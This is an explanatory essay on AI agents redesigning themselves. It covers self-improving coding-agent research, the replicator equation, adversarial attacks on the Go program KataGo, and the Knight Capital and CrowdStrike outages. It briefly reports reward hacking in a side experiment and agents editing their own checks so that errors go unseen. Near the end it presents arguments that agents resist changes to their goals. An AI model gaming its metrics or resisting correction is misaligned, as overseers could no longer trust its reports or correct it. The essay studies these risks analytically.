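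The tests come in stages to save money. On SWE-bench, where agents fix reported problems in real Python projects, each child first attempts 10 tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. A child that solves over 40% of these 60 tasks and ranks among the top two in the archive attempts another 140.

After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench had risen from 20% to 50%. In a separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in six languages, the score on the full benchmark rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The new features were sensible and fairly ordinary, such as editing a few lines instead of a whole file, or making several attempts at a task and picking the best. In a side experiment on reducing made-up tool results, the system raised its score without fixing the problem, although the researchers saw no hard-coded answers in the main runs.

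The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350, so about $14,000 of the total probably went to testing the 40 or so children that could still edit code.

Zhang and colleagues also ran weaker versions of the system:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Always builds on the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
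| Starting agent makes all the edits | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Always builds on the best agent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Full version | 50.0% | 38.0% |

The archive made a large difference. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, and a search that always built on the best agent would have abandoned them. They are like Alexander's animals with part of an eye, except that agents in the archive don't compete for food. The researchers fund the slack that the archive gives weak versions.

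### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin machine favours parents with high scores, on the assumption that an agent that codes well will also produce good successors. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption. Lineage fitness, the long-run success of an agent's descendants rather than its own immediate success, matters most in a long search.

Wang and colleagues use the biological term "clade" for an agent and all its descendants. *Clade metaproductivity* is the expected score of the best agent that the clade will contain when the search ends. They prove that, under simplifying assumptions, an agent that knew this quantity exactly could make the same choices as a Gödel machine. The assumptions are, among others, that only the final agent's score matters, that proofs use no resources, and that agents can repeat a test under the same conditions.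 These assumptions suit a laboratory better than a business, which has to earn money during the search and whose market doesn't reset between trials.

Nobody can observe clade metaproductivity in advance, so the Huxley machine estimates it as

(tests passed by the whole clade) / (tests taken by the whole clade)

Suppose agents A and B each have two children, and every agent takes 10 tests. A passes 6, and its children pass 4 and 2. B passes 4, and its children pass 7 and 6. A has the better score, but its clade has passed 12 of 30 tests (40%) and B's has passed 17 (57%), so the Huxley machine would usually build on B. The estimate is an average over the clade, whereas the definition concerns the clade's best agent. To bring the two closer, the machine gives more tests to agents that are doing well, which increases their weight in the average.

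It also separates testing from editing, so it can stop testing a bad child early. After *N* tests, it creates a new agent only if it has at most *N*^0.6 agents. A budget of 800 tests therefore allows about 55 agents.

Each system had used some measure to choose parents. After the searches ended, Wang and colleagues compared that measure with the best average score among the parents' descendants. In the table below, SICA is the Self-Improving Coding Agent, an earlier system that also relies on an agent's own score. The weighted correlations count estimates more heavily when they are based on more tests.

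| Basis of the estimate | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score, in SICA | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| Own score, in the Darwin machine | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| Clade estimate, in the Huxley machine | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 0.285 means an agent's own score accounts for only about 8% of the variation in its best descendant's performance. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers left the branch containing the best descendant out of the clade estimate. But each row comes from a different search with different agents, so the differences between rows are only approximate.

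The clade estimate is also no use for judging a new edit, because the edited agent has no descendants yet. The firm can use the estimate to choose which of its old versions to try again, but not to predict the effect of deleting the games.

The Huxley machine and the Darwin machine both started from 40% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. The Huxley machine reached 56.7% and the Darwin machine 53.3%. That is a difference of only two tasks, so the Huxley machine's lower computing time (517 processor-hours compared with 1,231) is stronger evidence of its advantage. A larger search, with 8,000 tests drawn from all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. On tasks from a related benchmark that the search had never used, the resulting agent scored 40.1%, compared with 34.8% for its ancestor, so at least some of the improvement carried over to new tasks.

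### Learning more from each failure

In both systems, each edit starts from the record of one failed task. In *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the agent compares several records instead. It may look for a weakness that shows up in two of its own failures, or take a task it failed and study how an agent from another lineage handled it.

They explain the benefit with a simple model in which each task requires certain features to work. If a task that needs ten features fails, any of the ten could be at fault. If a second failed task shares only three of those features, and the same fault caused both failures, the fault must be in one of those three. The model assumes that each feature is either right or wrong regardless of the others, so it leaves out the interactions that make real systems hard to predict.

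The Mendel machine raised the Polyglot score of a fairly small open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 50.8% to 93.3%. The same scaffold scored 96.9% with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. An agent without a good self-model can therefore make up for some of its ignorance by comparing records. But in these experiments it had unrestricted access to every other lineage's failures, which competing firms would probably keep to themselves.

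### Choosing changes by reading the code

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents ELITE, short for Explore-then-Integrate, a method in which a coding agent rewrites itself without using benchmark scores to choose which changes to keep. In each round, a language model reads the agent's source code and proposes seven separate improvements. The agent implements each one in a separate copy of its code. It then reviews the seven results, picks out changes that are useful and compatible, and writes them into a single new version. Automatic checks confirm that the program loads and runs.

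In one round, for example, one copy had learned to report whether a command had failed, and another could read very long outputs. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a test output with the correct failure code, which neither copy could do alone.

Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the Darwin and Huxley machines, which used scores on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro to guide their searches. They then tested the finished agents on the same 60 tasks and on 50 tasks from each of two other benchmarks. The scores are averages of three runs per method with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but the test counts, hours and costs for the Darwin and Huxley machines come from one run each:

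| Method | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot | Test runs during search | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% | | | |
| Darwin | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% | 810 | 43.2 | $45 |
| Huxley | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% | 800 | 15.7 | $30 |
| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% | 0 | 4.9 | $8 |

The hours partly reflect how many steps each system ran in parallel, so the costs are a better guide. All are far below the $22,000 cost of the first Darwin run, partly because this search was shorter and partly because the cost per test fell from nearly $6 to about 6 cents, even counting the edits. For changes to a scaffold, *c* in the break-even rule is now very small.

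ELITE's results are the best evidence so far that an agent can pick out good changes to itself in advance. In the first successful round of one run, six of the seven separate changes each raised the score on SWE-bench Pro from 60% to between 76.7% and 83.3%. By comparison, only about one idea in ten worked at the internet companies whose experiments Kohavi and colleagues collected.

However, the starting agent was much easier to improve than a mature website. It could edit a file only by rewriting the whole thing. Bostrom and Sandberg's question of why the improvement hadn't happened already has an easy answer here, because nobody had tried hard to optimise the agent. The first accepted update in this run added 21.7 points, and the next four together added only 5. When Ren and colleagues started from an established scaffold, mini-swe-agent, the first accepted update added only 1.6 points,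 although the score had risen from 71.7% to 83.3% by the sixth.

The language model had to notice that a tool fails to report errors, which any good programmer could do by reading the code. It didn't have to predict how training would change its own behaviour, something models do badly. So these results support premise 3 for the readable parts of an agent, but provide little evidence about edits to the model itself.

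### Gains that don't carry over

On SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot, the two benchmarks not used in the search, the Darwin and Huxley agents ended within 1.3 points of where they started, while ELITE gained 9.3 and 5.3 points respectively. This looks like Goodhart's law, since the test-driven searches apparently found changes that help only on the tasks they use as a proxy. One variant of ELITE tested all seven copies on 30 of the SWE-bench Pro tasks in each round and kept the best scorer. Its final agent scored 91.7% on SWE-bench Pro, the highest of any version with seven copies, but fell to 62% on Polyglot.

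Other results don't fit this explanation as well. A variant that made only one change per round, without access to scores, reached 81.7% on SWE-bench Pro but did not improve on the other benchmarks. In another variant without scores, a language model compared the copies in pairs to choose a winner, and the final agent fell to 46% on Polyglot. So avoiding the proxy was not enough to produce general improvements.

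A test-driven search can also produce broad improvements. With a different model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, the Darwin and Huxley agents both gained 6 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the Huxley agent gained 8 on Polyglot. In the original Darwin experiments, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice its ancestor's score. This may be because the earliest improvements to a crude agent help with nearly any coding task, and the search becomes narrower once it has found them.

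All these comparisons use few tasks and few runs. Each task on the two smaller benchmarks is worth 2 points, and the 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified come from only two software projects. Most of ELITE's variants ran once. On SWE-bench Pro, a score of 86% on 60 tasks has a standard error of about 4.5 points, so the three methods are practically tied. The test-driven agents' scores are probably also a little inflated, because they were selected and graded on the same 60 tasks.

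### How often the edits did harm

Only 51.3% of the child agents in the Darwin machine's SWE-bench run could still edit code. After 360 of its 800 tests in the Huxley comparison, SICA kept producing requests that were too long for the language model to process.

In ELITE's first successful round, the seventh copy solved only 2 of the 60 tasks (3.3%). If a good change gains about 20 points and a bad one loses 57, then by the break-even rule, installing a change at random raises the score on average as long as more than 74% of changes are good. In this round six of the seven were good (86%), so a random choice would have raised the score on average. But an agent that chose at random ten times at these odds would have only about a 21% chance of avoiding a bad change every time, and an agent damaged by a bad change would then have to repair itself.

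When Ren and colleagues removed the automatic checks, the agents' average score across the three benchmarks fell from 62.7% to 52.0%. The score on SWE-bench Pro barely changed, but the score on Polyglot fell by nearly 19 points.

The simple checks that prevented this confirm that the files compile, that the tools load, and that the agent can complete a few scripted exchanges without breaking the rules for calling its tools. They are crude. In one run they rejected seven separate changes, six of them wrongly. A program can also pass every check and still perform worse than its parent. Two of the five updates that ELITE accepted in that run lowered the score on SWE-bench Pro, and because the system did not use scores, it could not detect the drops and revert them. Later updates happened to make up the loss.

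The researchers could tolerate so many failures because each one happened in a sealed-off copy. If a child breaks, the researchers lose only what they spent making and testing it, and the parent is unharmed. *L* in the break-even rule is then almost zero, so an edit is worth trying if *p* is greater than *c*/*g*. The Darwin machine could therefore make progress even though nearly half its children were useless.

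### A fixed measure and no rivals

The Darwin machine improves only at coding, and relies on that skill to get better at improving itself. This wouldn't work for an agent that wrote poetry, since better poems don't lead to better code. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore also let the agent rewrite the procedure that produces its edits. Their agents improved at reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, and gave themselves a memory and a way to track their performance. The new editing procedure was still useful when the researchers moved it to a different task, grading solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems.

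This makes self-redesign less dependent on whether an agent's work happens to use the skills that editing requires. But the language model and the evaluation method stayed fixed, and the rule for choosing parents also stayed fixed in the main experiments. The researchers caution that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Even ELITE, which ignored scores while it worked, needed an outside benchmark to show that it had improved. The firm has no such benchmark for fitness. In all these experiments, the tasks also stayed the same however good the agents became, and one agent's success took nothing away from another. (The Red Queen Gödel Machine, a related system, changes its evaluation criteria during the search.)

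The lack of competition also affects which changes the agents make. Zhang and colleagues report that the Darwin machine's better agents cost more to run than the one it started with. The benchmark didn't reward saving money, so the search could add extra attempts and checks without any pressure to remove waste. In a market, the firm would have to pay for those extras, and a cheaper rival could take its customers even if the rival's routes were slightly worse.

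## Rivals that adapt and strategies that beat each other in cycles

Unlike a benchmark, a market changes in response to the agents competing in it. An edit that wins customers today may fail next year because rivals have copied or countered it. Biologists call fitness frequency-dependent when it depends on how common each strategy is among rivals. The back street, for example, saved the firm's fork five minutes at first but saved nothing once a thousand copies were using it.

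### The cost of arriving late

The replicator equation is the standard description of how strategies spread under frequency-dependent fitness. Let *x*ᵢ be the share of agents using strategy *i*, *f*ᵢ the average payoff of that strategy against the current mix, and *F* the average payoff of all agents. Then

d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*f*ᵢ − *F*)

so a strategy spreads while it does better than average. It makes no difference whether losers imitate winners or winners simply leave more copies.

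Suppose a win in rock-paper-scissors scores 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1, and 60% of agents play rock, 20% paper and 20% scissors. Paper then scores an average of 0.6 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.4 per game, while rock scores 0 and scissors −0.4, so paper spreads. Once paper outnumbers rock, scissors has a positive average score and spreads, and rock does the same once scissors outnumbers paper. Under the replicator equation, the mix follows a closed loop, reaching 60% paper a third of the way round and 60% scissors after two-thirds.

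Now suppose the agent chose paper at the start but took two-thirds of a cycle to install it. It earns 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.6 × (−1) = −0.4, even though its analysis was right when it made the choice and the edit works as designed.

More generally, suppose an agent always plays the best reply to the mix it saw some time ago. If the cycle is small and regular, its average payoff is cos(2π*d*) times what it would earn with no delay, where *d* is the delay as a fraction of the cycle:

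| Delay as a share of the cycle | Average payoff, compared with no delay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1/12 | 87% |
| 1/6 | 50% |
| 1/4 | 0 |
| 1/3 | −50% |
| 1/2 | −100% |

An agent that never changes earns zero over a full cycle because its gains and losses cancel out. So an agent that reacts with a delay of between a quarter and three-quarters of the cycle would do better by never changing.

The agent could do better still by forecasting the mix. If installation takes a third of a cycle, an agent facing 60% rock should install scissors, which will earn +0.4 when the mix reaches 60% paper. This works only while few agents do it, because if many install scissors in advance, the mix changes early and the forecast is wrong.

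### Lizards and the Red Queen

Male side-blotched lizards in California have orange, blue or yellow throats, and each colour goes with a different mating strategy. According to The New York Times (2026), orange males fight for large territories and often take females from blue males. Blue males guard one or two females and help their blue neighbours. Yellow males hold no territory and mate in secret with females that other males are guarding. They succeed mostly against orange males, who have too much ground to watch.

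In *The rock–paper–scissors game and the evolution of alternative male strategies* (1996), Barry Sinervo and Curtis Lively reported that the shares of the three types rose and fell over six years. Each type could invade another when rare but could itself be invaded when common. In *Evolutionary games, climate and the generation of diversity* (2017), Friedman, Magnani and colleagues fitted a version of the replicator equation to about 25 years of counts and recovered cycles of four to five years. Most of these lizards breed in only one season, so a male inherits a strategy that worked about a year earlier. This delay is a fifth to a quarter of the cycle, long enough to remove most or all of the benefit in the simple game above.

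The lizards may partly avoid this delay. In *The genetics, evolution, and maintenance of a biological rock-paper-scissors game*, Corl, Guzman and colleagues (2026) found that orange and blue males differ genetically, but yellow males have the same genetic background as blue ones. Corl suggests that a male may turn blue only if he wins territory. In the team's simulations, this flexibility preserved all three types better than a purely genetic system did.

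The firm could likewise keep several strategies and switch between them, which is much faster than redesigning itself. But it would have to maintain the strategies it isn't using, and a rival looking only at this quarter's accounts would delete its own unused ones.

Such balances don't always last. *Adaptive spread of a sexually selected syndrome eliminates an ancient color polymorphism* (2026) reports that the three throat colours of the common wall lizard coexisted for millions of years until a new form spread and eliminated the alternative colours. Coexistence can also depend on competition staying local. *Multi-strategy evolutionary games* cites an experiment in which three strains of *E. coli* that beat each other in a cycle all survived when they competed only with their neighbours, but one strain took over when they mixed freely. Digital firms that can sell anywhere may be closer to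 the strains that mixed freely.

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed that species must keep changing just to keep up. The Digital Atlas of Ancient Life's *5.3 Abiotic vs. biotic causes of macroevolution* reports that in 1973 he used the lifespans of 25,000 groups of organisms to argue that extinction rates stay constant over very long periods. This is odd if species adapt better and better to their surroundings, because old groups should then be safer than new ones. Van Valen's explanation, the Red Queen hypothesis, is that a species' surroundings include other species that are also evolving (Solé, 2022, *Revisiting Leigh Van Valen's "A New Evolutionary Law" (1973)*). The hypothesis is named after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place. Other biologists give more weight to climate and other physical changes, so a constant extinction rate does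 not prove that species are in an arms race.

### Superhuman Go programs with a cheap weakness

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained another program, an adversary, solely to beat it. The adversary could check how a fixed copy of KataGo would play in any position, but couldn't read its internal numbers.

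The first adversary won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ends the game. The researchers blocked this with a simple rule and trained a new adversary against the patched version. The new adversary instead got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole ring. It won over 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. Training it took less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

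This adversary is bad at Go. It beats KataGo but loses even to amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Strategies that beat each other in a loop like this form a nontransitive cycle.

The value of such an adversary depends on its mix of opponents. If it wins 97% of its games against KataGo and loses every game against anyone else, it wins more than half its games only when KataGo makes up more than about 52% of its opponents. The more competitors in a market adopt the same excellent design, the greater the benefit of building something that beats only that design.

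KataGo's developer responded by adding examples of the ring attack to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others:

- The version trained on examples never lost to the original adversary. The researchers then retrained the adversary against it, using 8% of the computing that the defence had used, and its win rate rose from 0% to 92%.
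- They also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender could beat all the earlier adversaries, but a new one won 81% of games against it at a moderate search setting, using less than 5% of the defender's computing.
- A Go program built on a different kind of neural network turned out to have the same weakness.

The nine rounds produced a defender that was harder to beat than the original when it searched longer, but finding a new weakness took much less computing than fixing the old ones. A rival that can buy the firm's services could query it in much the same way, for instance by requesting thousands of price quotes to learn when the firm bids too low. The Go attacks also relied on the defender staying the same while the adversary trained, so an agent that stops changing gives its rivals time to study it.

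### Programs that evolve against each other

Core War is a programming game from 1984 in which short programs share the memory of a simulated computer and try to crash each other. They can overwrite their rivals' instructions and their own. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and repeatedly modify such programs.

Researchers first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written ones. As a group, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones. Each evolved program beat or tied with only 27.9% of them on average, so optimising against one rival produced narrow specialists.

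In a second experiment, each new program had to beat earlier winners. Over successive rounds, the new programs did better against human-written programs they had never faced. Separate runs also converged on similar behaviour, although their code stayed different. Training against up to ten past winners, rather than only the latest one, produced 77% fewer cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. An agent that optimises only against its current main rival may therefore cycle through strategies that beat each other, while one that also trains against old rivals makes more general progress. However, the old winners never adapted, so the experiment was less demanding than a market, where rivals do adapt.

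The search kept the best program of each behavioural type, even if that program was weak overall. When the researchers removed this rule and kept only the best program overall, results got worse, especially in later rounds. The Darwin machine's results also got worse when it always built on its best agent.

A simple statistical model could also predict about 46% of the variation in how broadly successful a program was from its code alone. That gives some support to premise 3, that agents can tell which edits raise fitness, at least for general skill.

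### A ladder of skill with cycles around it

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, propose that most games people enjoy combine differences in general skill with cycles among players of similar skill. The differences in general skill are why people can get better at a game like chess. There are many ways to be mediocre but few ways to play almost perfectly or to lose to everyone, so the cycles are widest in the middle of the skill range and the structure is shaped like a spinning top.

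"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that a game has very long cycles if the players can exchange enough information before the result is settled. For example, two Go players could use their opening moves to spell out identification numbers. Each then looks up in a shared table who is supposed to win, and the designated loser loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including a single cycle through all the identification numbers. Go players can send each other at least 1,000 bits this way, so the game has a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies. No serious player would use any of these strategies, so they belong in the middle of the spinning top, at intermediate levels of skill.

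Czarnecki and colleagues sampled strategies from real games, including tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and StarCraft II, to test whether ordinary strategies fit the pattern, and found that they did. Human play seems to fit too. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) uses a billion games and finds most cycles at middling ratings, and *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in over 10,000 games of Chinese chess. Most players in the chess data also have middling ratings, so the pattern may partly reflect having more data there.

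Wang and colleagues present their Go adversary as evidence against the idea that cycles fade at high skill. The adversary shows that superhuman skill doesn't prevent cycles. But KataGo may still be far from perfect play, and Czarnecki and colleagues warn that training can produce weak strategies that beat a particular strong opponent.

The ladder is the main objection to relying on cycles to preserve slack. Speed, energy efficiency and accuracy help against every rival, so an agent can improve them without knowing what its rivals will do next. Suppose each strategy in a market has two versions, a playful one that plays board games and a lean one that doesn't, and playing lowers the payoff by 0.02 per unit of time against any opponent. Under the replicator equation, the ratio of lean to playful versions of the same strategy grows at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. That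 difference is always 0.02, because rivals affect both versions equally. If the two versions start out equally common, the lean ones outnumber the playful ones by ten to one after about 115 units of time, however much the strategies cycle.

So cycles could keep three kinds of delivery firm in business while competition removes the games from all of them. Cycles protect only the parts of a design whose value depends on the opponent, such as pricing, bidding or the choice of districts to serve. The games would be among these parts only if they helped the firm deal with unfamiliar rivals.

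How much skill reduces cycling depends on the kind of competition. Czarnecki and colleagues found games that don't fit the spinning top, including Blotto, where players divide a fixed number of troops among several battlefields. Any division loses to some other division, and playing better requires mixing more and more of them. Firms dividing a budget among districts face a similar problem, so skill might reduce cycling less in their market than in chess.

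### Changing the measure during the search

An agent can't compare its edits fairly if the measure keeps changing, but a fixed measure may stop being useful. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes the measure only at planned checkpoints. The system builds on the Huxley machine and evolves agents together with the AI evaluators that grade them. Between checkpoints, one evaluator grades every agent. At a checkpoint, a new evaluator replaces the old one only if it does better on a fixed set of examples with known answers, such as papers that human reviewers accepted or rejected. The system then deletes every score that depended on the old evaluator and keeps the rest.

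The gaps between checkpoints grow exponentially, which limits how many evaluations are repeated. If each checkpoint comes after twice as many evaluations as the one before, a search with 1,000 evaluations requires at most 2,000 repeat evaluations. Repeating all earlier evaluations after every new one would require about 500,000.

Iacob and colleagues compared their system with a similar one whose evaluator never changes:

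| Task | Fixed evaluator | Changing evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 75.0% | 82.1% |
| Polyglot | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Papers accepted, similar search cost | 21.8% | 38.8% |
| Papers accepted, about five times the search cost | not tested | 40.5% |
| Proofs, average score out of 7, about four times the search cost | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The proof scores have standard errors of about 0.4, so that difference could be chance. The acceptance rates come from a panel of four AI reviewers, one of which the new system had produced. The reviewers also disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the best writer's papers and another 86%. On DeepSWE, the two systems were about equal at the same search cost, but the one with the fixed evaluator then stopped improving.

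The paper-writing experiment included something like an arms race. The reviewer from the fixed system accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones. In the new system, later reviewers earned credit for rejecting AI-written papers that earlier reviewers had accepted, and the search found a reviewer that accepted AI-written and human-written papers at similar rates.

The firm could use this procedure by testing its edits for three months against a fixed set of simulated rivals, then updating the rivals and discarding the results that depended on the old ones. Its measurements of fuel per mile would still be valid. But the Red Queen machine also needs its fixed set of correct answers to check whether a new evaluator is better, and the firm has no equivalent for fitness.

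### Whether to follow rivals

The firm should react to a rival's move only if it can do so quickly enough. Suppose a market cycle raises the firm's income by 10% at its peak and lowers it by 10% at its trough, and the firm needs three months to choose, test and install a reply. If it does nothing, it loses 10% × *P*/π of a year's income in the bad half of the cycle, where *P* is the length of the cycle in years.

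| Length of cycle | Average benefit of reacting, compared with no delay | Loss from doing nothing in the bad half |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | −100% | 1.6% |
| 1 year | 0 | 3.2% |
| 4 years | 92% | 12.7% |

Slower cycles are easier to follow but cost more to sit out. A firm that earns 15% more than it spends could sit out any of these cycles, while one that only breaks even would need savings to get through the four-year cycle. Real markets are less regular, which makes forecasting harder and reduces both the gains and the losses from reacting late.

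Even when the firm can react in time, the edit has to stay useful long enough to pay for itself. If an edit takes *D* years to install, costs *c* and gains *g* a year until rivals counter it, it pays only if it stays useful for more than *D* + *c*/*g* years after the decision. An edit that takes three months, costs 0.5% of a year's income and gains 2% a year has to stay useful for more than six months after the decision. If rivals usually respond within four months of the decision, the edit will usually lose money, even if it works perfectly. An edit that saves fuel doesn't have this problem, because rivals can copy it but can't make the firm's vans burn more.

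Failing to make general improvements is more dangerous than sitting out a cycle, because no later upswing makes up for it. If rivals' improvements lower prices by 2% a year, a firm that stops improving loses its 15% margin in about seven years, or in about seven months if prices fall by 2% a month. Fast general progress therefore makes it riskier to stop changing, but when strategies cycle quickly, agents do worse if they keep chasing their rivals. Both can happen in the same market, and the firm should then keep improving its fuel use but keep its pricing strategy unchanged.

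Better tools for self-redesign may not change this much if everyone has them. If all the firms react twice as fast, the cycle may also run twice as fast, so each firm's delay stays the same share of the cycle. If only one firm halves its delay, from a quarter of a cycle to an eighth, it goes from gaining nothing by reacting to gaining 71% of what it would gain with no delay. In that case, the ability to redesign quickly is a general advantage, and competition would favour it.

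## Downtime, damage and errors that accumulate

A firm that finds a good edit in time still has to install it in a business that is already running. If installation takes the whole firm offline for a week, the firm loses 7/365 of its annual income, or 1.9%, which is almost as much as it would gain in the first year from deleting its games.

Downtime is the easiest of these costs to foresee, and human firms, which can be more likely to fail after a reorganisation, have others too. An agent can reduce many of them by keeping its old version, but restoring that version helps with some much more than with others:

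| Cost of a change | Example | What restoring the old version does |
|---|---|---|
| Time out of action | The firm is offline for a week | Ends the downtime but doesn't recover the lost income |
| Retraining | The route planner has to relearn skills that relied on the deleted code | Brings the old skills back |
| Lost compatibility | Partners' software can't read the firm's new invoices | Works if the partners haven't switched too |
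| Damage outside the agent | Customers leave after a week of lost parcels | Nothing |
| Changed goals | The new version wants different things from the old one | Works if the new version can't prevent it |

### Keeping a way back

The simplest protection is a backup, a saved copy that the firm can load if something goes wrong. The firm can also use a staged rollout, installing the new version in a few branches first and in the rest only if those few do well. Like a small live test of a fork, a staged rollout limits the damage from a fault that shows up quickly.

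A faster but more expensive protection is to keep the old version running as a spare beside the new one, so the firm can go back to it in minutes. Suppose servers cost the firm 20% of its income and the spare needs as many servers as the original. Keeping the spare for a week then adds about 0.4% of a year's income to *c* in the break-even rule, and a month adds 1.7%. When failure was easy to undo, deleting the games paid if *p* was above 0.24. With the spare, the threshold is 0.39 for a week and 0.91 for a month, which is higher than the 0.84 for a firm with no easy way back. So long protection can cost more than it is worth, which is a problem if the fault takes months to appear.

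### Knight Capital

In 2012 the American brokerage Knight Capital tried to replace an old, unused part of its software. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) described what happened in its 2013 order against the company, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

Knight had a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. It contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never removed. In 2005 Knight moved the code that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and did not test Power Peg afterwards. The new code in 2012 was meant to replace Power Peg and reuse its flag, a yes-or-no marker on each order that had once switched Power Peg on.

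Knight installed the new code in stages, on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. When the market opened on August 1, seven servers worked correctly, but on the eighth the flag switched on Power Peg, which kept sending orders because it received no signal to stop. In about 45 minutes, Knight made 4 million trades while processing 212 customer orders, and lost more than $460 million.

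While looking for the fault, Knight's staff made things worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Incoming orders still used the flag with its new meaning, so they set off Power Peg in the restored old code on those servers too. To undo a change safely, an agent has to restore everything the change affected, including the messages it exchanges with other systems.

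Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight also sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", but staff did not generally read messages of that type. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but the software didn't stop trading when the account passed it. According to Finextra's *Knight Capital reaches 12m SEC settlement over IT meltdown*, a group of investors saved Knight from bankruptcy, and Knight later merged with Getco.

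The case is a reason to delete things carefully, but also a reason not to leave useless parts in place. Power Peg did nothing for nine years and then nearly destroyed the company. Removing it from only most of the servers was the worst option, because the rest of the system then behaved as if it were gone from all of them. The firm would run a similar risk if it deleted its games from seven servers and reused their memory for customer records.

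Knight also lost far more than the 10% that the firm has been assuming for a failed edit. If failure would cost the firm a full year's income, it should delete the games for a one-year gain of 2% only if it is more than 98% sure that the deletion is safe.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs on its customers' computers. On July 19, 2024, it sent out a faulty update that left more than 8 million Windows machines restarting over and over, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*.

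CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that used 21 input fields, when the program that read it on each computer received only 20 values. When that program looked for the 21st, it read past the end of its data and crashed the machine. The Content Validator, a program that was supposed to catch faulty updates before release, also assumed there would be 21 values, so it let the file through. An agent that edits its own checks can likewise end up with checks that miss its errors. If an edit makes the firm count lost parcels as delivered, its on-time rate will look excellent and it will see no reason to restore the old version.

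The fault had been present since February, when CrowdStrike released the underlying feature. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary Root Cause Analysis Channel File 291* (2024) notes that earlier updates had worked as expected. The tests did not include an update that needed a specific value in the 21st field. So even a cautious rollout of the feature, with a week on 1% of computers and another on 10%, would have finished long before the fault caused a failure.

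A staged rollout of the July update would probably have caught the fault, because the crashes began as soon as computers received the file. CrowdStrike already used staged rollouts for changes to its main program. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike: Content validation bug led to global outage* explains that the company relied on the validator for "rapid response" updates like this one. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* lists staged releases for these updates among the later fixes. An agent that has to answer its rivals quickly will be tempted to skip the same step, because the market can change during each week of staging.

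About 99% of the affected software was back online after ten days, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). A computer that crashes whenever it starts can't easily download a repair. For the firm, ten days offline would cost 2.7% of a year's income, more than a year of playing games would cost. CrowdStrike's *Technical Details* notes that machines running Linux or macOS kept working because they don't use Channel File 291. A firm that runs two different designs could therefore keep half its branches open through a failure like this, but it would have to maintain both designs at all times.

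Knight and CrowdStrike are famous because their updates went so badly. These cases give an idea of how large *L* can be, but not of how often such failures happen. Even a very low rate matters to an agent that edits itself often. If a firm makes one edit a week and one edit in a thousand is ruinous, it has a 5% chance of ruin each year and a 41% chance over ten years.

### Keeping the same goals

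In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that intelligent agents will generally try to preserve their goals. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if its future versions also pursue that goal, so it has a reason to refuse any edit that would change it. The legal scholar Peter Salib has since argued that an AI might decline to improve itself because it, like its builders, could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its goals.

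Bill Hibbard gave a mathematical version of Omohundro's argument in *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011). He proved that a certain kind of agent will not choose to change its utility function, the rule that scores how good each outcome is. Everitt, Filan and colleagues examined which agents his result applies to in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016).

One of their examples is an agent whose goal is to win at chess. It discovers a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that gives every outcome the highest score. What it does next depends on how it evaluates the future:

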